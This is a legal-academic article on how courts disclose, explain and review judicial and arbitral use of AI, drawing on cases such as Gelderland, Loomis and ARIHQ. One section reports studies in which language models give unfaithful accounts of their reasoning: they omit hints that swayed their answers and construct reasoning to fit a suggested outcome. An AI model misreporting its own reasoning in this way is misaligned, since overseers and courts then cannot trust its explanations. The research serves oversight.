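- the location of any AI text, set apart by quotation marks, italics or similar.

Read literally, the general duty covers a judge who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, and the article does not specify whom the judge should tell. The detailed duty is more precisely targeted, but it applies only to generative AI. A tool that searches or sorts cases falls under the broader transparency principle in Article 3.15, which is meant to give the people affected full knowledge of the AI results and a real chance to contest them. In *T-323/24*, the Constitutional Court had already placed a burden of transparency on judges who use AI.

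The weak point is timing, because Article 10 lets judges disclose everything in the decision itself, even in a footnote or an annex. A party may therefore receive a complete account of the prompts only when its one remaining option is to appeal.

**Canada.** Under the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the court will not use "AI, and more specifically automated decision-making tools" to make judgments or orders without first consulting the public. It will also consult those concerned before any specific use that may affect the profession or the public. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* lists this under "Disclosure is required". That heading overstates the commitment, because the public learns from a consultation that the court is considering a tool, but a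 later litigant would not learn whether the judge had used it.

It is also unclear whether the commitment covers ordinary chatbots, because the words "more specifically" could limit it to software that makes decisions. In its principles, the court expects judges and clerks to verify any AI output they "may be inclined to use in their work", so it seems to assume that some use will happen without a consultation. The court does publicly announce one use of AI, which is to help the language specialists who translate its decisions. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, still reported the 2025 commitments as the court's position.

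**Victoria.** The commission recommends that judges should not have to disclose supportive uses of AI, and that courts should publish an inventory of the AI tools they develop, buy or make available. It would encourage judges' staff to discuss their own use with the judge. The commission reasons that there is less need to disclose a tool that does not affect the outcome. But its examples of supportive uses include summaries, chronologies and help with complex research on a single issue, and any of these can affect the outcome if the judge relies on them. The commission accepts that it is hard to distinguish supporting a decision from replacing the decision-maker. The inventory would also omit a chatbot that a judge opened on a personal phone.

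The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. Under the guidance, users should consider whether to disclose AI use, to whom, and whether doing so fits with local rules, confidentiality and their other obligations, according to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025). A judge who considers all this and decides not to disclose has followed the guidance. The guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, so litigants cannot easily find out what to expect. Local practice may not help them much, since each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, as a Texas federal judge told Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

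**California.** The Judicial Council of California (2025) requires local court policies under rule 10.430 to include disclosure requirements, but those policies do not cover judges' adjudicative work. In February 2025, before the rule, the council's task force issued a model policy that called for a label or watermark on work given to the public if a substantial portion was AI-generated. For adjudication, standard 10.80 provides only that a judge "should consider whether to disclose" generative AI used to create content provided to the public. Because the standard depends on what the public receives rather than what influenced the judge, a judge who used AI to summarise the testimony but wrote the judgment unaided would arguably have no duty even to consider disclosure.

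The New York state courts' interim AI policy took effect in October 2025. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) lists its main requirements as using only approved tools, reviewing their output thoroughly and completing training. The report mentions no duty to tell the parties that AI was used. The committee that drafted the policy also opposes making lawyers disclose AI use in their filings, because it considers disclosure unnecessary once someone has carefully reviewed the text. Yet its subcommittee on bias concluded that litigants must be able to understand how a tool reaches its conclusions and to challenge its outputs. To do that, litigants would first have to know that the judge used one.

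Under Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act, a court that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell them so. This duty should apply from December 2027, with the rest of the postponed rules. It protects only natural persons, so a company in a commercial dispute could not rely on it, and it does not cover tools that are not classified as high-risk.

### The case for disclosure

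A fair hearing gives each side a chance to answer the material that may influence the decision. An AI summary or draft can influence the decision, and often the judgment will not show that it did. So a party needs to know about the AI use to contest it. A working group of the New York City Bar Association, cited by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, adds that disclosure would help appeal courts review decisions and let the public object to inappropriate uses. The group recommended seriously considering an ethics rule that would require judges to disclose AI use in decision-making.

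Representatives of Victoria's Supreme Court rejected this view. They told the commission that a court's reasons "stand on their own" and that an appeal can correct any error in them. An appeal works for errors visible in the reasons, such as an invented precedent, which the loser can look up whether or not AI produced it, but it works badly for omissions, such as the customer's missing email. A builder who had forgotten the email would see nothing to appeal, though knowing that the judge had relied on a summary would at least give them a reason to compare it with the file. Victoria's Coroners Court, however, wanted to encourage disclosure.

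### Secrecy, clerks and needless challenges

Judges deliberate in private so that they can try out ideas and change their minds without pressure. The Supreme Court's representatives relied on this when they opposed making staff disclose AI use, saying that how a judge works is a matter for that judge. But a judge can state that a tool summarised the transcript without revealing doubts about the witnesses. The objection is stronger against Colombia's duty to record prompts. A prompt such as "give me the best arguments for dismissing this claim" may reveal a provisional view that the judge later abandoned, and judges who expect to publish their prompts may stop asking for the opposing argument. It would be better to publish the purpose of the use and keep the prompts in a protected record that an appeal court can inspect if needed.

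Another objection is that judges do not disclose what their clerks drafted or what they typed into a legal database. The April 2025 edition of the English guidance, since updated, likewise said that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. New Zealand's guidelines tell judges that they need not disclose chatbot use.

The comparison with older methods of research is fair when a search leads the judge to a published case, because the judge cites the case and the parties can read it. It fails when the answer itself becomes part of the decision, as with a chatbot's estimate of a repair bill, which has no equivalent in a database of judgments. A clerk who telephoned a builder for an estimate would create the same problem, and no court would excuse the call as preparatory work. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct forbids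 judges to investigate the facts of a case independently, including online. For facts, then, the comparison supports telling the parties that AI was used.

The most practical objection to disclosure is that it invites pointless appeals. Losing parties might attack any judgment that mentions AI, even if the judge only used it to correct spelling, and judges would respond by avoiding useful tools or not disclosing them. Voluntary disclosure is rare in Brazil, where judges choose whether to mention AI. Courts could discourage weak challenges by requiring the loser to show how the AI use could have affected the result. They could also require less disclosure, because parties would learn nothing from a notice on every judgment that the court may have used AI, and would soon stop reading it. Colombia has had its broad disclosure duty for nearly two years, so counting the appeals that rely on it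 would be a better guide than predictions.

These objections apply much less to disclosing the uses of AI that matter than to disclosing every use. It would be sensible to base disclosure on what a party could have said in reply. If AI introduces a fact that neither side has raised, the judge should put it to them before deciding. If AI summarised the evidence or drafted the analysis, a sentence in the judgment would usually be enough, since the parties already know the evidence and can check what is missing. Courts can list spelling and scheduling tools in a public inventory. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, South Korea's guidelines take a similar approach in criminal cases. They call for sufficient information about AI use in matters that significantly affect the defendant's rights to a defence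 and to counsel. Arbitrators can go further and agree the terms of disclosure with the parties in advance.

### The solar panels in Gelderland

On 7 June 2024, a judge at the District Court of Gelderland, in the Netherlands, decided a dispute between neighbours. One neighbour's building work had reduced the output of the other's solar panels, and the judge had to estimate the loss. With the help of ChatGPT, the judge estimated that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years on average, settled on 27.5, and used an electricity price of €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. The judge had not put these figures to the parties.

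The choice of lifespan within ChatGPT's range could move the compensation for future losses by a fifth in either direction. By 2024 the panels were about 15 years old, so a life of 27.5 years left 12.5 years of future losses. A life of 25 years would have left ten, and one of 30 years would have left 15. If the judge had told the parties about the estimate first, the owner might have produced the manufacturer's guarantee, and the neighbour might have had evidence that these panels were wearing out.

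The judge met the basic requirement of disclosure by naming ChatGPT in the judgment, but the parties learned of the figures only when they learned the result. Even Colombia's detailed rule would not clearly have prevented this, since the judge could have recorded the model and the prompts in the same judgment. In California, the judge would only have had to consider disclosure. Quebec addresses the problem more directly by advising against using AI to find outside information that the parties have not debated.

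Older law goes further, because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles the parties to know and comment on all evidence or observations that may influence the court. In *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the Czech Constitutional Court had relied on documents it gathered itself without showing them to the applicants. This reasoning applies in much the same way whether a court gets its material from a ministry, a newspaper or a chatbot, so a judge may have to reveal what a chatbot supplied even in a country with no rule on AI. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines for American judges, links disclosure under local rules to the duty to avoid *ex parte* communication, which is contact about a case in the absence of one or both sides.

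A reasonable defence of the Gelderland judge is that Dutch judges may rely on common knowledge and general experience without evidence, and have wide freedom to estimate damages that nobody can calculate exactly. The average price of electricity is easy to find in official statistics and might count as common knowledge. The working life of a solar panel from 2009 is harder to treat that way, because it depends on the product and the installation, and few people could give a figure without looking it up. The freedom to estimate also does not explain why the parties should have no say in what goes into the estimate.

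The judge could easily have remedied this by sending both sides the two figures and their sources and giving them two weeks to respond. The source matters as well as the number, because a party might accept 27.5 years from an engineer but want to check it if it came from a chatbot that cited nothing. If the judge had replaced ChatGPT's answer with a published study, the parties would no longer have needed to know about ChatGPT, but they would still have needed to see the study.

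### Judge Newsom's dictionary

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, has been much more open about his use of language models. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (May 2024), the question was whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" applied to a man who had installed an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the ordinary meaning of the word. He described the experiment, including his prompts and the answers, in a concurring opinion. He argued that such models could be useful alongside dictionaries because they learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing.

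Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon* that September. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether the cashier had been "physically restrained". Newsom asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The 30 answers varied slightly in wording but broadly agreed. He found the variation reassuring, since ordinary speakers would also give slightly different definitions.

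The parties in these cases did not get to comment on the AI answers beforehand either, but that was much less of a problem than in Gelderland. Neither result depended on the answers, because the court decided *Snell* on other grounds and *Deleon* on binding precedent. Newsom was also asking what words mean, which judges have always researched for themselves, and he published enough for anyone to repeat the test and criticise it. In Gelderland, ChatGPT's figure for the life of a solar panel was factual evidence, and the court used it directly in its calculation.

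Even so, private research into word meaning is not always safe. In *Snell*, Newsom also asked the models whether installing an in-ground trampoline *is* landscaping, which was the point in dispute. A judge cannot look that up in a dictionary, and a model's yes or no looks more like an opinion on who should win. Before letting such an answer decide a case, a court should invite the parties to respond, as American appeal courts often do before relying on a point that neither side has argued. French civil procedure already requires a judge to invite the parties' observations before basing a decision on a legal ground that the judge raised.

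## Explaining the tool and giving reasons

A party who learns that the judge used AI will want to know why the judge reached this result and what the tool contributed to it. Most courts have to give reasons for their decisions, as they did long before AI. Far fewer have to explain what the tool contributed, and some would be unable to.

### Reasons and tool explanations

Reasons justify a decision in law by setting out which facts the adjudicator found and on what evidence, which rule applies, and why the rule leads to this result. A tool explanation covers only how the AI system reached its output and what weight that output had. Because it describes something that happened, it can be judged only on its accuracy and not, like reasons, on whether it is good law.

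Two American risk scores show that explaining a tool and giving reasons for a decision can each happen without the other. The points for the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment are public, so a defendant can recalculate the score by hand. If a judge wrote only "score of six, detained", the defendant would know how the tool worked but would have no reasons, since a number does not show that the law permits detention. With COMPAS, a judge can justify a sentence at length by the offence and the defendant's record while nobody in the courtroom knows how the program calculated the score, which is roughly what happened when Eric Loomis was sentenced.

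### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences and alleged that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

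The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment with three scores from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

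Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had calculated his scores because its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know either, and did not even know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because he could not check their accuracy, they described a group rather than him, and they took his sex into account.

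In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected these claims. For his claim about accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence based partly on a report the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions with their answers, one of which was that police had arrested him 12 times, so he could correct any wrong answer and argue that the scores were mistaken.

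This reply is the weakest part of the judgment, because a defendant who can check only the answers cannot tell how much an error matters. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after a parole board had refused to release him. The weights were secret, so he could not show how much the error had raised his score.

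The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. It held that this would raise a due process problem if the score determined the sentence, but that considering the score alongside other factors gives the judge fuller information. It also noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases.

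The court held that including sex makes COMPAS's predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on it. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state thought the program only compared men with other men.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may it be the determining factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what else independently supports the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must list these limits in writing and warn the judge that:

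- the developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change; and
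- Northpointe developed it for the corrections department and not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to send an offender to prison, but may use it to help assess whether the offender could be safely supervised in the community. If the judge decides that supervision would not be safe, prison is usually the only option left. Loomis's judge reasoned much like this.

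The court upheld the sentence largely because the judge said at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may well have been right, since Loomis's own lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge to the same sentence if nobody had mentioned the scores. But the judge had already seen three high scores when he formed his view, so neither he nor anyone else could test what sentence he would have given without them.

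Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that is hard for a judge to maintain in practice. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She pointed out that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused a brief from Northpointe when, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

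### American law after *Loomis*

Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect Loomis's due process rights. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) focused on the written warnings and argued that they were unlikely to make judges more sceptical. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about a score does not learn how serious those questions are, or whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or ignore it. The warnings can help a defence lawyer argue against the score, but they do not explain it.

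The secrecy may also protect little of value. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that COMPAS's developer, now called Equivant, still publishes limited documentation, and that researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a simple weighted sum. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds, courts could switch to a formula that everyone can read and lose almost no accuracy.

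The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, which left the ruling in force in Wisconsin without endorsing it. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected two similar challenges in 2018 but did not settle the due process question, because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. A Kansas appeal court held in *State v. Walls* (2017) that a defendant was entitled to see his complete risk assessment, not just a summary. That ruling goes no further than *Loomis*, because Loomis had the questions and answers from his own assessment.

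Litigants have done better outside sentencing. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston teachers to take their due process claim to trial because they had no way to verify the scores that a company's secret software gave them. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered the makers of DNA-matching software to let a defence expert examine the source code under a confidentiality order. Courts are stricter about evidence of guilt than about information for sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence mostly do not apply, but that is a poor reason to let a secret formula affect the length of a prison sentence.

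Since 2019, an Idaho statute has barred anyone who builds or uses a pretrial risk tool from invoking trade secrecy to keep its workings from a party in a criminal case. The United States has no equivalent national rule, so a defendant's access to the formula still depends on the state and the stage of the case.

### Trade secrets in Europe

The EU's main ruling on trade secrets and automated decisions came from a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision was unsure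 what the company had to disclose, so it asked the EU Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a company's automated credit check on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result might help.

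A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. This is much better than the solution in *Loomis*. A judge in Wisconsin could have examined the COMPAS formula in private and decided what Loomis needed to know, without revealing anything to Northpointe's competitors.

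The ruling would not have directly helped a European defendant in Loomis's position. Directive 2016/680, which covers data protection in criminal justice, has no matching right to information about the logic of a decision. In a civil case, the litigant would first have to show that the judge's decision counted as automated, perhaps by arguing from *SCHUFA* that the judge drew strongly on the tool's output. The GDPR also allows national law to restrict the right to information in order to protect judicial independence. For courts, the ruling is more useful as a standard for what a good explanation contains.

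The suggestion about changed data is particularly useful for language models, whose "formula" is billions of numbers that a litigant cannot interpret. In the builder's case, the court could run the tool again with the customer's email placed prominently in the file. If the new draft favoured the builder, the parties would learn that the tool had missed the email the first time, which they could not learn from a description of its architecture.

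### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can use it when:

1. a deployer takes a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
2. the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way; and
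3. the person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person may then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If the builder lost after a judge used a high-risk drafting tool, the builder would ask the court, not the software company. The judgment should already contain the main elements of the decision, so Article 86 adds the explanation of the AI's role. A litigant could not use Article 86 to question the other side's lawyers about their tools because, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out, the Commission's draft guidelines treat those tools as outside the justice category.

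It is unsettled whether the right covers court judgments. The wording suggests that it does, because Annex III lists tools that assist judicial authorities, and Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure but not courts. But recital 171 describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on an AI output, and a judge who reviewed an AI draft will reply that the decision was based mainly on the evidence. Article 86 also allows exceptions in EU or national law, and a government could argue that the secrecy of judges' deliberations is one.

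Article 86 is probably best read as covering judgments, but the word "mainly" could leave the right to an explanation with little effect. A litigant's claim to an explanation weakens the more control the judge had over the decision, but the litigant needs the explanation to find out how much control that was. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must allow people to challenge AI decisions effectively. A litigant would therefore need the explanation before the time limit for an appeal runs out, but Article 86 sets no deadline for providing it.

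The dates are confusing too. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, did not amend it. But the rules that the regulation postponed to December 2027 include those that classify court tools as high-risk. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposal, officials explained that Article 86 can have no practical effect until then, because no system yet counts as high-risk.

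Some litigants may have to wait even longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, its providers and public-sector users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a court could buy another copy of an old product in 2028 and still benefit. Courts that want to avoid explaining their tools therefore have some incentive to buy them early and not change them significantly.

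### The duty to give reasons

The European Court of Human Rights has long held that the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the Convention includes a right to reasons. How much a court must write depends on the case. It does not have to answer every argument, but it must address any that could decide the outcome. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction had argued that the claim was out of time. The appeal court ruled against him without mentioning the argument, and the European Court found a violation because nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

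That case resembles the builder's. If the builder's lawyer had argued that the email restarted the limitation period, a judgment that did not address the argument would probably breach Article 6, whether the omission came from an AI draft or a tired judge. If the lawyer never raised the argument, the duty to give reasons would not help the builder.

For centuries, English judges had no general duty to give reasons, although they usually gave them. The Court of Appeal recognised the duty for trial judges in *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), on the ground that a losing party needs to know why they lost and whether they can appeal. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), it held that a judge must identify the issues vital to the conclusion and explain how they were resolved. In Wisconsin, a sentencing judge who does not explain their reasoning has misused their discretion.

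The duty to give reasons is therefore much the same in both traditions, but the English remedy is unusual because an appeal court can send an inadequate judgment back and invite the judge to supply the missing reasons. This was already risky, because a judge who has decided a case will tend to defend the result. It is riskier now that a judge can get convincing reasons from a language model within a minute.

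Neither tradition requires judges to write their own reasons. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the trial judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the winning side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved of the practice but held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues independently. The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar view of courts that adopt a lower court's reasoning. In *Helle v. Finland* (1997), it required such courts to have addressed the essential issues and not merely endorsed the lower court's findings. On this approach, reasons drafted by an AI system can satisfy the duty to give reasons, provided the judge really considered the case.

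Some decisions come without reasons. Juries in England and the United States give none, and the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit can affirm a decision in one word. If AI influenced such a decision, the parties would have nothing to examine.

### Whether good reasons are enough

Many judges would say that they don't need to explain the AI tool if they give good reasons for the decision. This argument is stronger than it may sound to people who work on AI. Anyone can check whether the statute says what the judge claims, whether the witness gave that evidence, and whether the conclusion follows. Lawyers have never required judges to say where their ideas came from, and if the reasons pass these checks, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the judge found the argument in an AI draft, found it in a textbook or thought of it alone.

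Parties could not get a reliable account of how a judge reached a decision. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and explained their choice. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A judge's sincere account of why one witness seemed more honest may be no more reliable. If the law accepts such accounts from humans, it seems unfair to ask more of software.

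The comparison with humans is limited, though, because a court can rerun a tool with one fact changed but can't do this with a judge. Legal systems therefore don't have to tolerate the same ignorance about software that they have had to tolerate about judges.

The argument from good reasons also works better for law than for facts. A reader can look up the statute and test the legal reasoning without knowing where it came from. But reasons based on an AI summary can be accurate and still leave out an important witness. A risk score is even harder to check, because "high risk of reoffending" looks like a finding but is a claim based on statistics the reader can't see. In both cases the tool supplied part of the evidence, which parties are already entitled to test.

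Reasons are also weaker evidence of careful thought when a language model can write them for any outcome. Before AI, a long judgment that dealt with every argument was fairly good evidence that someone had worked through the case. Now a judge could choose the winner on instinct, ask a model for 20 pages supporting that choice, and receive a text that passes every test in *Ruiz Torija*. An appeal court would find nothing wrong with the reasons, even though they had played no part in the decision.

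### When a model explains itself

A judge might try to get a tool explanation by asking the tool. If the draft rejects the builder's claim, the judge can type "why did you find no acknowledgment of the debt?" and will receive a clear answer, but that answer is more generated text. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, but several experiments have found that these are often not faithful.

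In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning to support it. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern, much as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

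Another of their tests is closer to what a judge does. The models read about two people from different social groups and had to decide, on weak evidence, which of them had done something. The researchers then swapped the evidence between the two. The models sometimes counted a detail against one person but dismissed the same detail when it pointed to the other, often in line with a stereotype. Each explanation looked reasonable on its own, and the bias showed only when the researchers compared the two versions.

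Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a judge should not take the detail in an explanation as a sign that it is accurate.

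A few experiments have examined a model's internal computations. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. When a user suggested an answer to a harder calculation, the model worked backwards from that answer to produce intermediate steps that led to it. A judge who tells a tool which party should win and then asks for its analysis similarly risks getting reasoning constructed to fit that outcome.

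These results come from older models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. In a 2025 study, however, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints that a model had to work through to benefit from, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. The reasoning therefore seems fairly informative about hard steps that the model cannot do without writing them down. It is less informative about simple influences that need no working out, such as a defendant's name or a confident assertion by one side, which are the influences a court would most want to know about.

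So a court should not accept a model's account of itself as the tool explanation, although the account may suggest where to look. Better evidence comes from tests and from records of which documents the tool received, what the judge asked for, what the tool returned, and what the judge changed. If the role of a particular fact is in dispute, the court can remove or alter that fact and rerun the tool several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. These tests require the same version of the model, but companies regularly retire old versions, sometimes before an appeal is over. A court that buys a tool should therefore require the supplier to keep each version available until the cases that used it have ended.

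## How courts review decisions shaped by AI

A party who finds an invented case in a judgment or award still has to persuade a court to act. The court has to decide whether the adjudicator used AI, whether they still made the decision themselves, whether the fault matters if the result may be right, and what to order. Since 2024, courts in Colombia, Quebec, South Africa and India have dealt with such challenges. They disagree most about whether a defective decision can stand if its result is correct.

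### Proving that the adjudicator used AI

A judge's use of AI is easiest to prove when the judge admits it. In January 2023, a Colombian judge upholding an order that exempted an autistic child from medical fees put some questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the answers into the judgment. Colombia's Corte Constitucional reviewed that judgment in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) and did not have to investigate whether the judge had used AI. Judges therefore have some reason to conceal their use of AI, because a judge who hid the same use might have escaped review.

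Without an admission of AI use, the evidence usually comes from false citations, as in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home, Centre de Santé Osman, sought about $1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period when it said it had beds ready but was not paid. Under the governing agreement, it had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, and only written consent could extend the deadline. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ, the association representing such homes, gave notice on 1 August 2024, about two and a half years late.

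The parties chose an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was late. ARIHQ and Osman had argued that Quebec law forbids parties to agree on their own limitation period, so the arbitrator had to explain why the 90-day clause was valid. To do so, the arbitrator cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the three decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal publisher confirmed that the award did not exist. The real decision with the most similar number concerned a deadline in the Labour Code, not in a contract.

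The health authority argued that, without an expert, the court could not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI or even that the cited decisions were false. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that civil claimants need to prove facts only on the balance of probabilities, and that the court could use the reference numbers to determine whether the decisions existed. The second point is convincing, because looking up a case takes no computer expertise. But looking up the decisions does not establish where the false references came from, and Sheehan mentioned no prompt, log or admission.

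False authorities can also come from a party's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated an order in a divorce case because it cited two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. A court should therefore rule out the lawyers as the source before it blames the adjudicator. Sheehan pointed out that the false references were in the arbitrator's own analysis, while all the other case citations were in the summary of the parties' arguments. That makes the lawyers an unlikely source.

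The lawyers in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, dealt with this point more thoroughly. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, ordered that they stay and later enforced the order while the father tried to appeal. Shortly before three judges heard the father's challenge to the enforcement, his lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's second judgment. The mother's lawyers and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg bar agreed that the list was accurate. The father's lawyers accepted that the mother's junior counsel had not supplied the false references, although the judgment attributed some of them to her.

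Some of these discrepancies are stronger evidence of AI than others. Most were real cases with wrong references, a mistake that people made long before computers. A few were quotations that came wholly or partly from a different judgment. Only one cited case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon [sic] SA*, did not exist, and the acting judge cited it in five paragraphs. A fictitious case with a plausible name, year and page number is hard to explain without a language model. Justice Opperman, who wrote a separate opinion, called AI hallucination the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*. But she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because he had not yet had a chance to answer.

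If every citation in a decision is real, the challenger has less evidence of AI use. In April 2025, John LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. According to the petition in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the arbitrator mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article, then issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, with facts that were untrue or not in the record. LaPaglia's side also showed ChatGPT a passage from the award, and its output described the passage as probably AI-generated.

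These allegations are unproven and vary in strength. Two are weak evidence that AI wrote the award, because ChatGPT cannot reliably recognise AI-written text and a person can write 29 pages in 15 days. Facts from outside the record are better evidence, and would be a problem even if a person wrote the award. A court can also dismiss such a petition for lack of jurisdiction, without examining the award. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over a request to set an award aside.

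The adjudicator usually has the best evidence of how AI was used, and the secrecy of deliberations protects that evidence. If a party shows that the adjudicator's own analysis cites an authority that does not exist, a sensible compromise would be to let the reviewing court ask the adjudicator for a short statement of which tool they used, at what stage and for what purpose. The statement would reveal nothing about the adjudicator's view of the witnesses, and the court could take a refusal to provide it into account.

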